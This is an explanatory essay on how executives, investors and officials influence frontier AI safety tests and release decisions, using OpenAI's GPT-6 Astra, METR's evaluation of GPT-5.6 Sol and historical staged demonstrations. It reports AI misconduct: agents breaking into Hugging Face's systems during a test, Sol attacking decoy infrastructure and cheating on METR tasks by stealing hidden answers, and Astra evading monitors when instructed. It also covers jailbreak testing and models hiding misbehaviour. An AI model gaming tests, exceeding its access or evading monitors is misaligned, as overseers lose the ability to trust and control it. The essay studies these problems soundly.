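# How regulators, executives and investors influence AI safety evaluations and release decisions

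## Who tests an AI model before release, and who decides

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. Companies that build these models test them for danger before letting customers use them. These structured tests, called safety evaluations, examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. The company's own engineers and scientists run most of them, and outside specialists and government laboratories run some. A chief executive who answers to a board usually decides whether to release the model. Investors, business partners and public officials also have reasons to care about the decision and its timing.

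A developer decides whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with which safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists several routes, including gradual release and access granted case by case. In a staged release, selected users get the model before others. Large developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking test results to required safeguards and release decisions. The law now requires some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, exists to meet the company's obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. At launch, the developer normally also publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

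### From the end of training to launch

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company wrote about it at several stages. It presumably got more scrutiny than an ordinary model, though. In July, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra then became the first model that OpenAI placed at "Critical" in cybersecurity. Critical is the higher of the company's two thresholds for dangerous ability.

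Testing begins before training ends. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the preceding few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, staff built a new set from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. While working through the set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts then directed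 it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. Based on this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group may find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. It decides by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than by a score alone.

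Testers inside and outside the company, called red-teamers, next attack the safeguards by trying to get forbidden help out of the model with tricks known as jailbreaks. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. After the Hugging Face incident, staff also built decoys to test whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its work. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra in none. Results like these go into a second document, the Safeguards Report. After reading it, the advisory group can recommend release, request more testing, or judge the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions.

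Outside testers evaluate a model at the company's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, and describes a review of confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI's framework commits it to third-party evaluation only where it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Quartz reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to give the US government access to new models before and after public release. Executive Order 14409 has since involved federal officials in the review of models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

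The advisory group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the remaining risk and makes the go/no-go decision. The framework allows that person to decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board is above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

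These rules date from April 2025 and may have changed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) still named the same two bodies but in looser terms, saying that staff "may" review their determinations with the advisory group and that the board committee may oversee them. Neither *Path to Astra* nor *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), the summary published on release day, names the person who approved Astra's release or discloses what the advisory group recommended. OpenAI writes that it believes the safeguards are sufficient.

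The chain is a little different at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, whose safety framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain why it is going ahead with a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the decision if it rests partly on marginal risk (the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose). Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the Trust can also request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

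OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

A company's release of a model to its own employees, before any public launch, usually goes unnoticed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often reach employees first, and that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public launches. They add that some researchers suspect internal rules for these decisions are largely absent. OpenAI has since described some of its rules. For Astra, it set up an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as its makers intend and can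 block internal use. In November it wrote that a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to customers.

### Who has power over a release, and what a delay costs them

A non-technical stakeholder is any person or body with power over a release whose role is not to run or assess the tests. The term applies regardless of education, and many AI executives trained as engineers or researchers and can read an evaluation well. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, published in 2024, names Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of the board's safety committee. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, a retired army general and a former general counsel of Sony. All four, including Kolter, count as non-technical stakeholders in that role because company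 leaders brief the committee on tests that other people have run.

Executives lose ground to competitors when they delay a release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade report, cites OpenAI's statement that suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Safeguards cost money even when they don't delay a release. Constantin put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But a bad release can also have legal consequences. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general on 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control". Executives who remember that lawsuit may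 consider a few more weeks of testing worthwhile.

Directors share both worries less directly, since they answer for the company's conduct and its commercial health but depend on management for most of what they know. Investors pay for computing long before a model earns anything, so a later launch delays their return. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) places investors and insurers among the groups that need reliable ways to check whether a developer's promised safeguards exist, since an accident can destroy the value of what they hold or insure. Cloud partners, which rent out computing power and resell access to models, lose sales until a model is released, but they also have their own customers to protect from a model that misbehaves.

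Ministers and heads of government see frontier models partly as national assets. In the statement that InfoCom summarises, OpenAI links states' growing interest in the most powerful systems to national security and competitiveness. Politicians risk being accused of helping foreign rivals if they delay a domestic launch, and they share the blame for any disaster if they allow it. Regulators and legislators have less to lose from waiting. A delay gives them time to test, write rules and warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but they face criticism if the public decides that they blocked something useful for no good reason.

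That last complaint can be fair. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model from November 2026, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as severe. Such flaws stay open longer while defenders lack the tool, although the same tool in an attacker's hands would be worse than the wait. OpenAI responded by releasing the model in stages, first to a few vetted customers and then to the rest of the approved group over the following weeks.

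### Direct and indirect influence

What all these people can change comes down to the time that testers get, the form of the release, and the independence of the findings, meaning the testers' freedom to choose tests, take the time needed, reach unwelcome results and publish them without penalty. Outsiders can observe the form of a release fairly easily by looking at who may use the model. They can see a launch date too, but seldom how many days the testers had before it. Independence is harder still to observe. A published report with no bad news in it could mean a safe model or a cautious author. (OpenAI's summary for Astra does contain bad news: the company reports there that the model's written reasoning has become harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.)

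Influence is direct when a person with authority gives an order, sets a deadline or uses a veto. Examples include the chief executive's go/no-go decision and a board's reversal of it. Influence is indirect when it comes from the conditions under which testers work, such as who pays them, who gives them access, who appoints them, and what they expect their superiors to want. OpenAI's framework allows several kinds of indirect influence. The chief executive, or the designated deputy, appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and decides what resources the safety work receives. The group must also try to keep its recommendations narrow and disrupt the company's plans as little as possible, provided that the recommendations still reduce the risk of severe harm. This can reasonably be read as a request for the least disruptive fix that works. An adviser who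 hopes to be reappointed might also take it as a hint to ask for little, though the rules themselves are not evidence that this has happened.

Developers can also influence outside assessors by controlling their access. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Under its programme of November 2026, OpenAI took in staff from four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scope is very narrow, that only two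 of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors may ask to speak to employees whom it has not approved in advance. The terms of access affect which findings are likely, even though nobody has forbidden any.

Indirect pressure can also widen testing. Officials did not order any tests in the same programme, but they helped to bring in four sets of outside testers. ITPro interprets the programme as a concession to politics, and OpenAI links it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the company had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

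### How outsiders know any of this

Few people witness a release decision, and most of them work for the company. Inside accounts therefore tend to come from unnamed sources in the press, company statements, or litigation.

Press reports of a company's internal changes can conflict with the company's own account. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accounts could be partly true, for example if the company had moved people and kept the team's name, but outsiders cannot check.

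Company statements are better evidence of what a company did than of why. OpenAI's posts on Astra give dates, scores and release conditions that outsiders can compare with events. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. That may be true, but the only people who witnessed the decision are those making the statement. Third parties also cannot verify some published figures, such as OpenAI's scores for how well its successive models predict text, because the scores come from the company's internal code.

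Lawsuits can become valuable sources later if they make documents public, but at the start they present only one side's case. California's attorney general, for example, alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety, a claim that a court still has to test.

Outside assessors might eventually supply something better, within limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms Apollo Research accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

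## Demonstrations for officials, executives and investors

Officials, executives and investors rarely run safety evaluations themselves. More often, developers show them a model at a demonstration, a staged event in which the presenter chooses the tasks. Demonstrations differ from tests in who picks the tasks, whether the model could have failed, who can repeat the exercise, and how much the audience can check. The two can still look alike, because in both someone gives the model a task in front of witnesses.

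When a presenter picks tasks that worked in rehearsal, a demonstration shows that the model can do those tasks but almost nothing about how often it fails. Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks of some kind and always fails the rest. The presenter keeps five tasks that worked and shows the audience five successes in a row. If audience members take these for a random sample, they will be too impressed. A model that can do 90% of the tasks would get five random ones right 59% of the time, compared with 8% for the 60% model, so they would have good reason to think they had seen the better model. But either model would have produced the same demonstration, because the presenter selected the tasks.

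### Witnesses, repetition and theatre

Seventeenth-century experimenters had to work out who must see a result before everyone else should believe it. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) examines how the English natural philosopher Robert Boyle persuaded people to accept results from his air pump, which drew the air out of a glass vessel. Few people could check his results, because pumps were expensive and unreliable and only a handful existed in the first decade. Boyle therefore sought more witnesses in three ways. Experimenters ran early trials in the Royal Society's public rooms, and his collaborator Robert Hooke drew up a procedure for those present to sign the record. Boyle also published instructions so that others could repeat the work, although years later he had heard of only one or two working pumps elsewhere. Finally, he described his experiments at great length, including the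 leaks and failed attempts, so that readers could picture an experiment well enough to judge it without having been there, which Shapin calls "virtual witnessing". Shapin and the historian Simon Schaffer developed the argument in their 1985 book *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*.

A system card is a kind of virtual witnessing, and it does the job well or badly depending on how much its writers include about methods and failures. A live demonstration supplies direct witnesses instead, but they see only the final performance. The rank of the witnesses can mislead too. Shapin points out that Boyle named his most eminent witnesses, and that people of the time trusted Oxford professors over Oxfordshire peasants. The presence of a cabinet secretary may similarly lend weight to an AI demonstration, even if the secretary has no particular ability to judge it. (Boyle's professors were at least mathematicians.)

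Wally Smith (2009) described information technology demonstrations as a "theatre of use", in which the presenter acts out a situation where people already use the system. The audience watches a real machine and a performance at the same time. Such a performance needn't be dishonest. Wagner and Capucciati (1996), in *Demo or Die*, discussed the visual design and story of a demonstration they had designed for the software company SunSoft. They openly called it "primarily a marketing tool, not a product", but it ran on the technology it advertised. Guests can learn what the makers think their system is for, but someone else has to test how it performs in unscripted use.

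### Two crashes in 1984

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished demonstrations from experiments in a 1988 article on two staged crashes. In his usage, an experiment has an uncertain outcome, and specialists may argue about what it means. In a "display of virtuosity", experts perform something they have already mastered, and the audience sees none of the experts' earlier doubts.

The first crash took place in Britain, where the state electricity board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in thick steel containers called flasks. Critics worried that the board tested only scale models, and at speeds well below those of a real train crash. On 17 July 1984 the board ran a 140-tonne locomotive and three carriages into a full-sized flask at 100 miles an hour. Two thousand spectators watched from grandstands, and the event was broadcast live on national television (Blythe, Hart and colleagues,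 *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*). The flask lost almost none of its internal pressure. Straight afterwards, the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything" (Collins and Pinch, 2002, *Crash!*).

The Central Electricity Generating Board was confident before the crash that the flask would survive. Engineers had already crashed quarter-scale models, and no flask had leaked. The board's brochure for guests, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), predicts that the flask will emerge unscathed and calls the crash "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise". The board had arranged the event after MPs, trade unionists and local councillors worried that the public did not understand its safety record.

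The crash was also the less severe of two big tests that year. In March engineers had dropped a full-sized flask nine metres onto an anvil, the impact test that international regulations prescribe. Blythe and colleagues give a peak force of 75 meganewtons for the drop and 29 for the crash. A nine-metre fall ends at only about 30 miles an hour, but the anvil doesn't give way, so the flask and its shock absorbers have to take nearly all the energy, whereas a locomotive absorbs some of it by crumpling. Viewers who judged the tests by speed would have thought the 100-mile-an-hour crash was more severe.

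The crash was not a fraud. The engineers pointed the flask's weakest part, the joint between lid and body, towards the train, and they adjusted the locomotive to exceed its rated top speed. But other choices were easier on the flask, or at least left questions open. According to the Central Electricity Generating Board, the flask was made from a single block of forged steel, a newer design that was replacing the original ones. The plan included no fire, although the regulations require an assessment of how a flask would survive 30 minutes at 800°C after the impact tests. Anyone worried about an older flask, or about a crash followed by a fire, would have had to read the board's research.

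In December 1984, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 in the California desert. Its fuel contained an additive that, in small-scale tests, had stopped spilled fuel from igniting and spreading flames. The pilot was supposed to land the aircraft with level wings among steel posts, which would slice open the fuel tanks. According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), the left wing hit the ground too early and the aircraft swung round. A post destroyed an engine on the right wing, and a fireball engulfed the fuselage. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely. The FAA then gave up its attempt to make airlines use the additive.

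Supporters of the additive replied that it had prevented an even hotter fire. They had some grounds for disputing the result, since the crash hadn't gone as planned. They could also have pointed out that each engine carried a device that turned the treated fuel back into nearly ordinary jet fuel, so some of what burned around the broken engine may have had little protection. But real crashes don't follow plans either, and *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985) treats the impact as survivable despite the deviation. NASA concluded that the additive was ineffective in realistic conditions. More test crashes might have settled the dispute, but in Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984*, the NASA scientist Albion Bowers says that nobody repeated the test, partly because so few aircraft are available.

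The sociologist Trevor Pinch described this kind of dispute in general terms in 1993. Engineers never test a technology in exactly the situations it will later face. They have to judge whether the test resembled real use closely enough for the result to apply, and anyone who dislikes the result can dispute that judgement. AI evaluations have the same weakness, and OpenAI's doubts about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench are an example. Testers can argue about how closely a test resembled real use because they know how they built it, but guests at a demonstration usually don't have enough information to do so.

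People watching a demonstration may also feel surer of the result than the testers do. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that "distance lends enchantment": the further people are from scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them. The British engineers knew that most of their model crashes had sheared a lifting fitting off the lid and that some had knocked the head off a bolt, while television viewers saw a wrecked train and an intact flask.

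### Three showings of OpenAI models

OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4 to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was closer to a test than most. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor. Gates describes the event in his 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school students take for university credit. The model could not be specifically trained on the exam's questions. Gates expected this to take two or three years, but that September he watched OpenAI's staff give the model the exam. It got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest grade.

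Gates chose the exam, the model could have failed it, and someone outside the company marked it. This made it a much better test than a presenter's five favourite tasks. But OpenAI had known for months which exam was coming, and Gates had no way to search the training data for the questions, so he mostly had to trust the company on that point. The exam also provided little evidence about safety, such as whether the model would help a user who wanted to do harm, or how often it made things up outside biology.

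The demonstration convinced Gates that he had seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface, but it's hard to trace a particular decision to it. Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Gates's enthusiasm presumably helped, but he had left Microsoft's board in 2020 and doesn't connect the investment with the exam in his essay. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about six months after the demonstration.

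In January 2025 OpenAI's Altman previewed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for a more political audience at an off-the-record event near Capitol Hill. The fullest account here, *The AI Deep State?* in the partisan magazine The New American, is an unfriendly retelling of an Axios report. Guests included Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Senator Mike Rounds. Altman talked about science, education, health and government services, and predicted "a big, big efficiency gain".

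The guests could learn that such agents existed and that OpenAI intended to release one within the quarter, which may have been valuable for officials who had thought of AI as a chatbot. The guests had little basis for estimating how often the agent failed or what it would do with a malicious instruction, unless OpenAI volunteered that information. Hooke wanted witnesses to sign their names to what they saw, but OpenAI's event was off the record. Its guests couldn't discuss it publicly, so outsiders couldn't easily compare what the guests had seen with the product released later. The New American connects no official's decision to the preview, and OpenAI had already planned the release.

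The audience in April 2026 knew much more about the subject. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks for approved defenders, to about 50 federal cyber defence practitioners in Washington. Most of them oversaw day-to-day security work. People with that background can tell a serious software flaw from a trivial one, and they are more likely than a senator to notice when a presenter has picked an easy target. But they couldn't learn from OpenAI's examples how well the model would work on their own agencies' systems, many of which are old and difficult to repair, or how many false alarms it would raise there.

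OpenAI had begun releasing the model a week earlier, so these guests had no say in that decision. They had to decide whether their agencies should apply for access, and government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Axios also reports that OpenAI was starting briefings that week for Five Eyes partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States) to get them vetted and signed up. The Washington event was therefore partly a sales event, but it also offered agencies a way to get better evidence than a demonstration, because those with access could run the model on their own software and count the mistakes.

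### When officials run the model themselves

A former federal official described this step from watching a model to running it in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The official, who spoke anonymously, said that intelligence agencies and others had been able to look at earlier models, but with "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected the model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to say "just give us your tool" and continue alone. The remarks concerned a draft order under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for 90 days before release. Trump postponed the order hours before its planned announcement.

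When a company employee runs the demonstration, officials mostly see what the company already knows about its model. Officials who run the model themselves can use tasks from their own work, including secret ones they would never describe to a developer. They can repeat a task twenty times to see whether the first success was luck, and they can give a rival's model the same task. This testing requires skilled staff and computing power, which a demonstration doesn't. It also depends on what the company provides. If officials get a version with its safeguards switched on, they could miss abilities that an attacker might later unlock.

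The official's contrast is probably overstated. CyberScoop notes that technical agencies in the United States and Britain had already received earlier models for testing before release, so the old arrangement included more than demonstrations. The official was also relaying what people in the administration said they intended, which is weaker evidence than results would be. Agencies do seem to want test results of their own. Axios reports that in April 2026 the National Security Agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards.

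### Demonstrations of danger

Tests are much more informative than demonstrations, but demonstrations are still worthwhile, mainly because they reach people who will not read a report. A minister might leave a long system card to an adviser and still remember, months later, having watched a model break into a computer. The British electricity board had published evidence on its flasks for years and found that the public still wasn't reassured. A demonstration can also lead people to ask for a proper test, which may be its most useful effect.

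Demonstrations can convey danger as well as promise, and they are better suited to conveying danger. One success proves that a model can do something. If it breaks into a well-defended system in front of experts, it has that ability, even if it fails later. Safety is harder to demonstrate. If a model refuses all 50 harmful requests a presenter makes, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, even if the requests were a fair random sample. If the presenter chose the requests, the rate could be almost anything. Similarly, the train crash could show only that one flask survived one accident, but the board wanted people to draw a conclusion about every flask on the railway.

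This advantage holds only if the audience can rule out tricks. The audience should ask whether staff gave the model hints, weakened the target's defences, or supplied information that a real attacker wouldn't have, and how many attempts failed first. A single demonstration can't distinguish a model that succeeds every time from one that succeeds once in a thousand tries. The less reliable model may still be dangerous if each attempt takes little time or money, but it poses a different danger.

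Sceptics often reply that frightening demonstrations are just marketing. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general sale is also claiming that the model is very good. The April 2026 event gives this some support, since the ability that made GPT-5.4-Cyber risky also made it attractive to defenders. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic, which had recently restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations because of its cyber risks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was almost certainly making a pitch when he told the guests, according to Axios, that OpenAI's approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools.

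But a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true. The motive is less informative than what the company gave up and whether people with their own access found the same thing. Anthropic gave up sales, at least in the short run, by withholding Mythos from the public. This is evidence for its claims, but not conclusive, because scarcity can make a product more desirable and 40 large organisations may be excellent customers. Axios reports that most companies with access to Mythos or OpenAI's model were using them to look for exploitable flaws in their own systems. They probably would have stopped if the models had found nothing, but their continued use doesn't show how much the models found.

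Confirmed flaws are stronger evidence. For instance, Mozilla, not OpenAI, rated the Firefox flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber as severe. Mozilla knows its own code and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. OpenAI could still advertise such a result, but that wouldn't make the flaws less real. The charge that a demonstration is just marketing is most convincing when a company stages a frightening one, publishes no method, lets nobody else repeat it, and then sells the model without restrictions anyway.

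## From test results to a release decision

Even a well-run safety evaluation only produces scores, and someone still has to decide whether to release the model. At a large developer, testers collect raw results, experts judge how far to trust them, staff compare them with a threshold and write a summary, and an executive acts on the summary. People have to leave out details at every step, since no chief executive can read thousands of transcripts, but they tend to drop doubts about the results before they drop the conclusions.

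For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a protein test meant to help assess whether Astra could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. Staff couldn't test that directly, so they tested a related skill, predicting how mutations change what a protein does. They took unpublished laboratory measurements for 411 mutations of SHP2, a human protein that poses no threat itself, gave Astra about half of them and asked it to predict the rest. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time, Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60.

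OpenAI chose the 0.60 threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the choice as difficult and preliminary. It is also uncertain how closely skill with SHP2 tracks skill at designing pathogens, and the testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use models after the tests. Someone deciding on a release who reads only "below the threshold" doesn't learn about these uncertainties or how far below the threshold the model scored. On another biology test, about engineering the shells of viruses, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, but a score of 0.1 would also have been reported as "below the threshold".

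Developers could allow for such doubts with a safety margin, for example by acting at 0.50 if they think the danger starts at 0.60. The European Union's code of practice requires a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. The researchers also warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

The safeguards chapter of Astra's system card condenses the internal Safeguards Report, itself a summary, and leaves out details that might help attackers. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the version the leadership read contained more doubts than the public one.

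### When a risk is low enough

Suppose the decider does get an honest estimate, p, of the probability that a model is dangerous. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and D the loss from withholding a safe one. L and D can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

If the decider releases the model, the expected loss is p × L, because the harm happens only if the model is dangerous. If the decider withholds it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × D. Releasing is better when p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

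p < D / (D + L)

If the testers put p at 5% and everyone agrees that L is 100, people can still reach different decisions because they disagree about D, the loss from withholding a safe model. Someone who sets D at 1 has a limit of 1/101, or about 1%, and withholds the model. Someone who sets D at 10 has a limit of 10/110, or about 9%, and releases it. Since both already accept the test, more evidence will lead them to the same decision only if it moves p below about 1% or above about 9%. Otherwise they have to argue about whether D is above or below about 5.3, the value at which the limit equals 5%.

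The rule also reveals a decision-maker's unstated assumptions. Anyone who releases a model at p = 5% is acting as if D were at least a nineteenth of L. OpenAI's framework contains no such figures. It asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

No company could compensate the victims of harm on that scale, so much of L would fall on people outside the company. The developer bears a larger share of D, through lost sales and lost ground to competitors, although users and defenders lose something too. Suppose that D is 1 and L is 100 for society as a whole, but an executive counts only the tenth of the harm that would hit the company. Even a well-informed executive would then release the model at any risk below 1/11, or about 9%, while society would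 accept a risk of only about 1%.

In practice, decision-makers have more than two options. If a developer restricts a model's most dangerous abilities, and this cuts L from 100 to 15 while keeping most of the model's benefits, even the person who puts D at 1 has a limit of about 6% and can agree to a release at p = 5%. Decision-makers can also wait for more tests. The person who puts D at 10 expects to lose 5 by releasing now. A perfect test would remove that loss, so this person should accept waiting for one if the expected loss from the delay is less than 5. Real tests are far from perfect, so they justify shorter delays.

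### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Applying the rule requires a value for p, which even careful testers may struggle to provide. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's strongest model until Astra replaced it. METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes half the time. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

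Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark it. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
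|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each method has reasonable arguments for it. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so someone who wants to know whether Sol could replace a programmer should probably count cheating as failure. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case a failure mark understates its ability. Leaving out the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the middle interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success makes some sense if the worry is what a model can achieve by any means, although breaking a test is a different skill from completing a month-long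 project.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A decision-maker who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would think that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier that year. If a company had a rule to halt at 40 hours, its decision would depend on how METR chose to treat cheating.

METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A decider could reasonably conclude that p was low for this danger. But OpenAI had the most to gain from the launch and had supplied some of the evidence, and the long-term trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it.

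The cheating is also evidence about Sol's tendencies. METR was somewhat reassured by it, because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI caught and reported other incidents. METR would worry more if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since those models might have learned to hide it. This concern is hard to fit into a summary for executives, who will naturally take a falling count of incidents as good news.

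A wide interval complicates a release decision only when it straddles the risk limit. In an earlier report, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes and still called the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, presumably because even 350 minutes was well short of what METR feared.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI used a third wording on 18 August 2026, between its first warning about Astra on 7 August and its finding of 1 September. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.

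"Cannot rule out" meant that the testers had not shown that Astra was below the threshold. The probability that it was above the threshold could have been 10% or 80%, so a decision-maker couldn't have put the phrase directly into the rule. The phrase was still enough to justify minor precautions. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a few weeks' delay, any probability above about 1% is a reason to wait, and OpenAI did pause some of its work on the model. But the phrase would have been a weak reason to cancel Astra altogether.

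The later finding rested on much better evidence, but it still required judgement. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical in either of two ways. One is to find unknown flaws and build working attacks, without human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. (A hardened system has extra protection against intruders.)

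In the browser and operating-system tests mentioned earlier, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, and the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system also succeeded within 12 hours.

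Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It is debatable whether all this amounts to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's answer seems right to me, because wrongly clearing Astra could help someone attack a hospital or a bank, which is worse than the unnecessary safeguards that would follow from wrongly calling it Critical.

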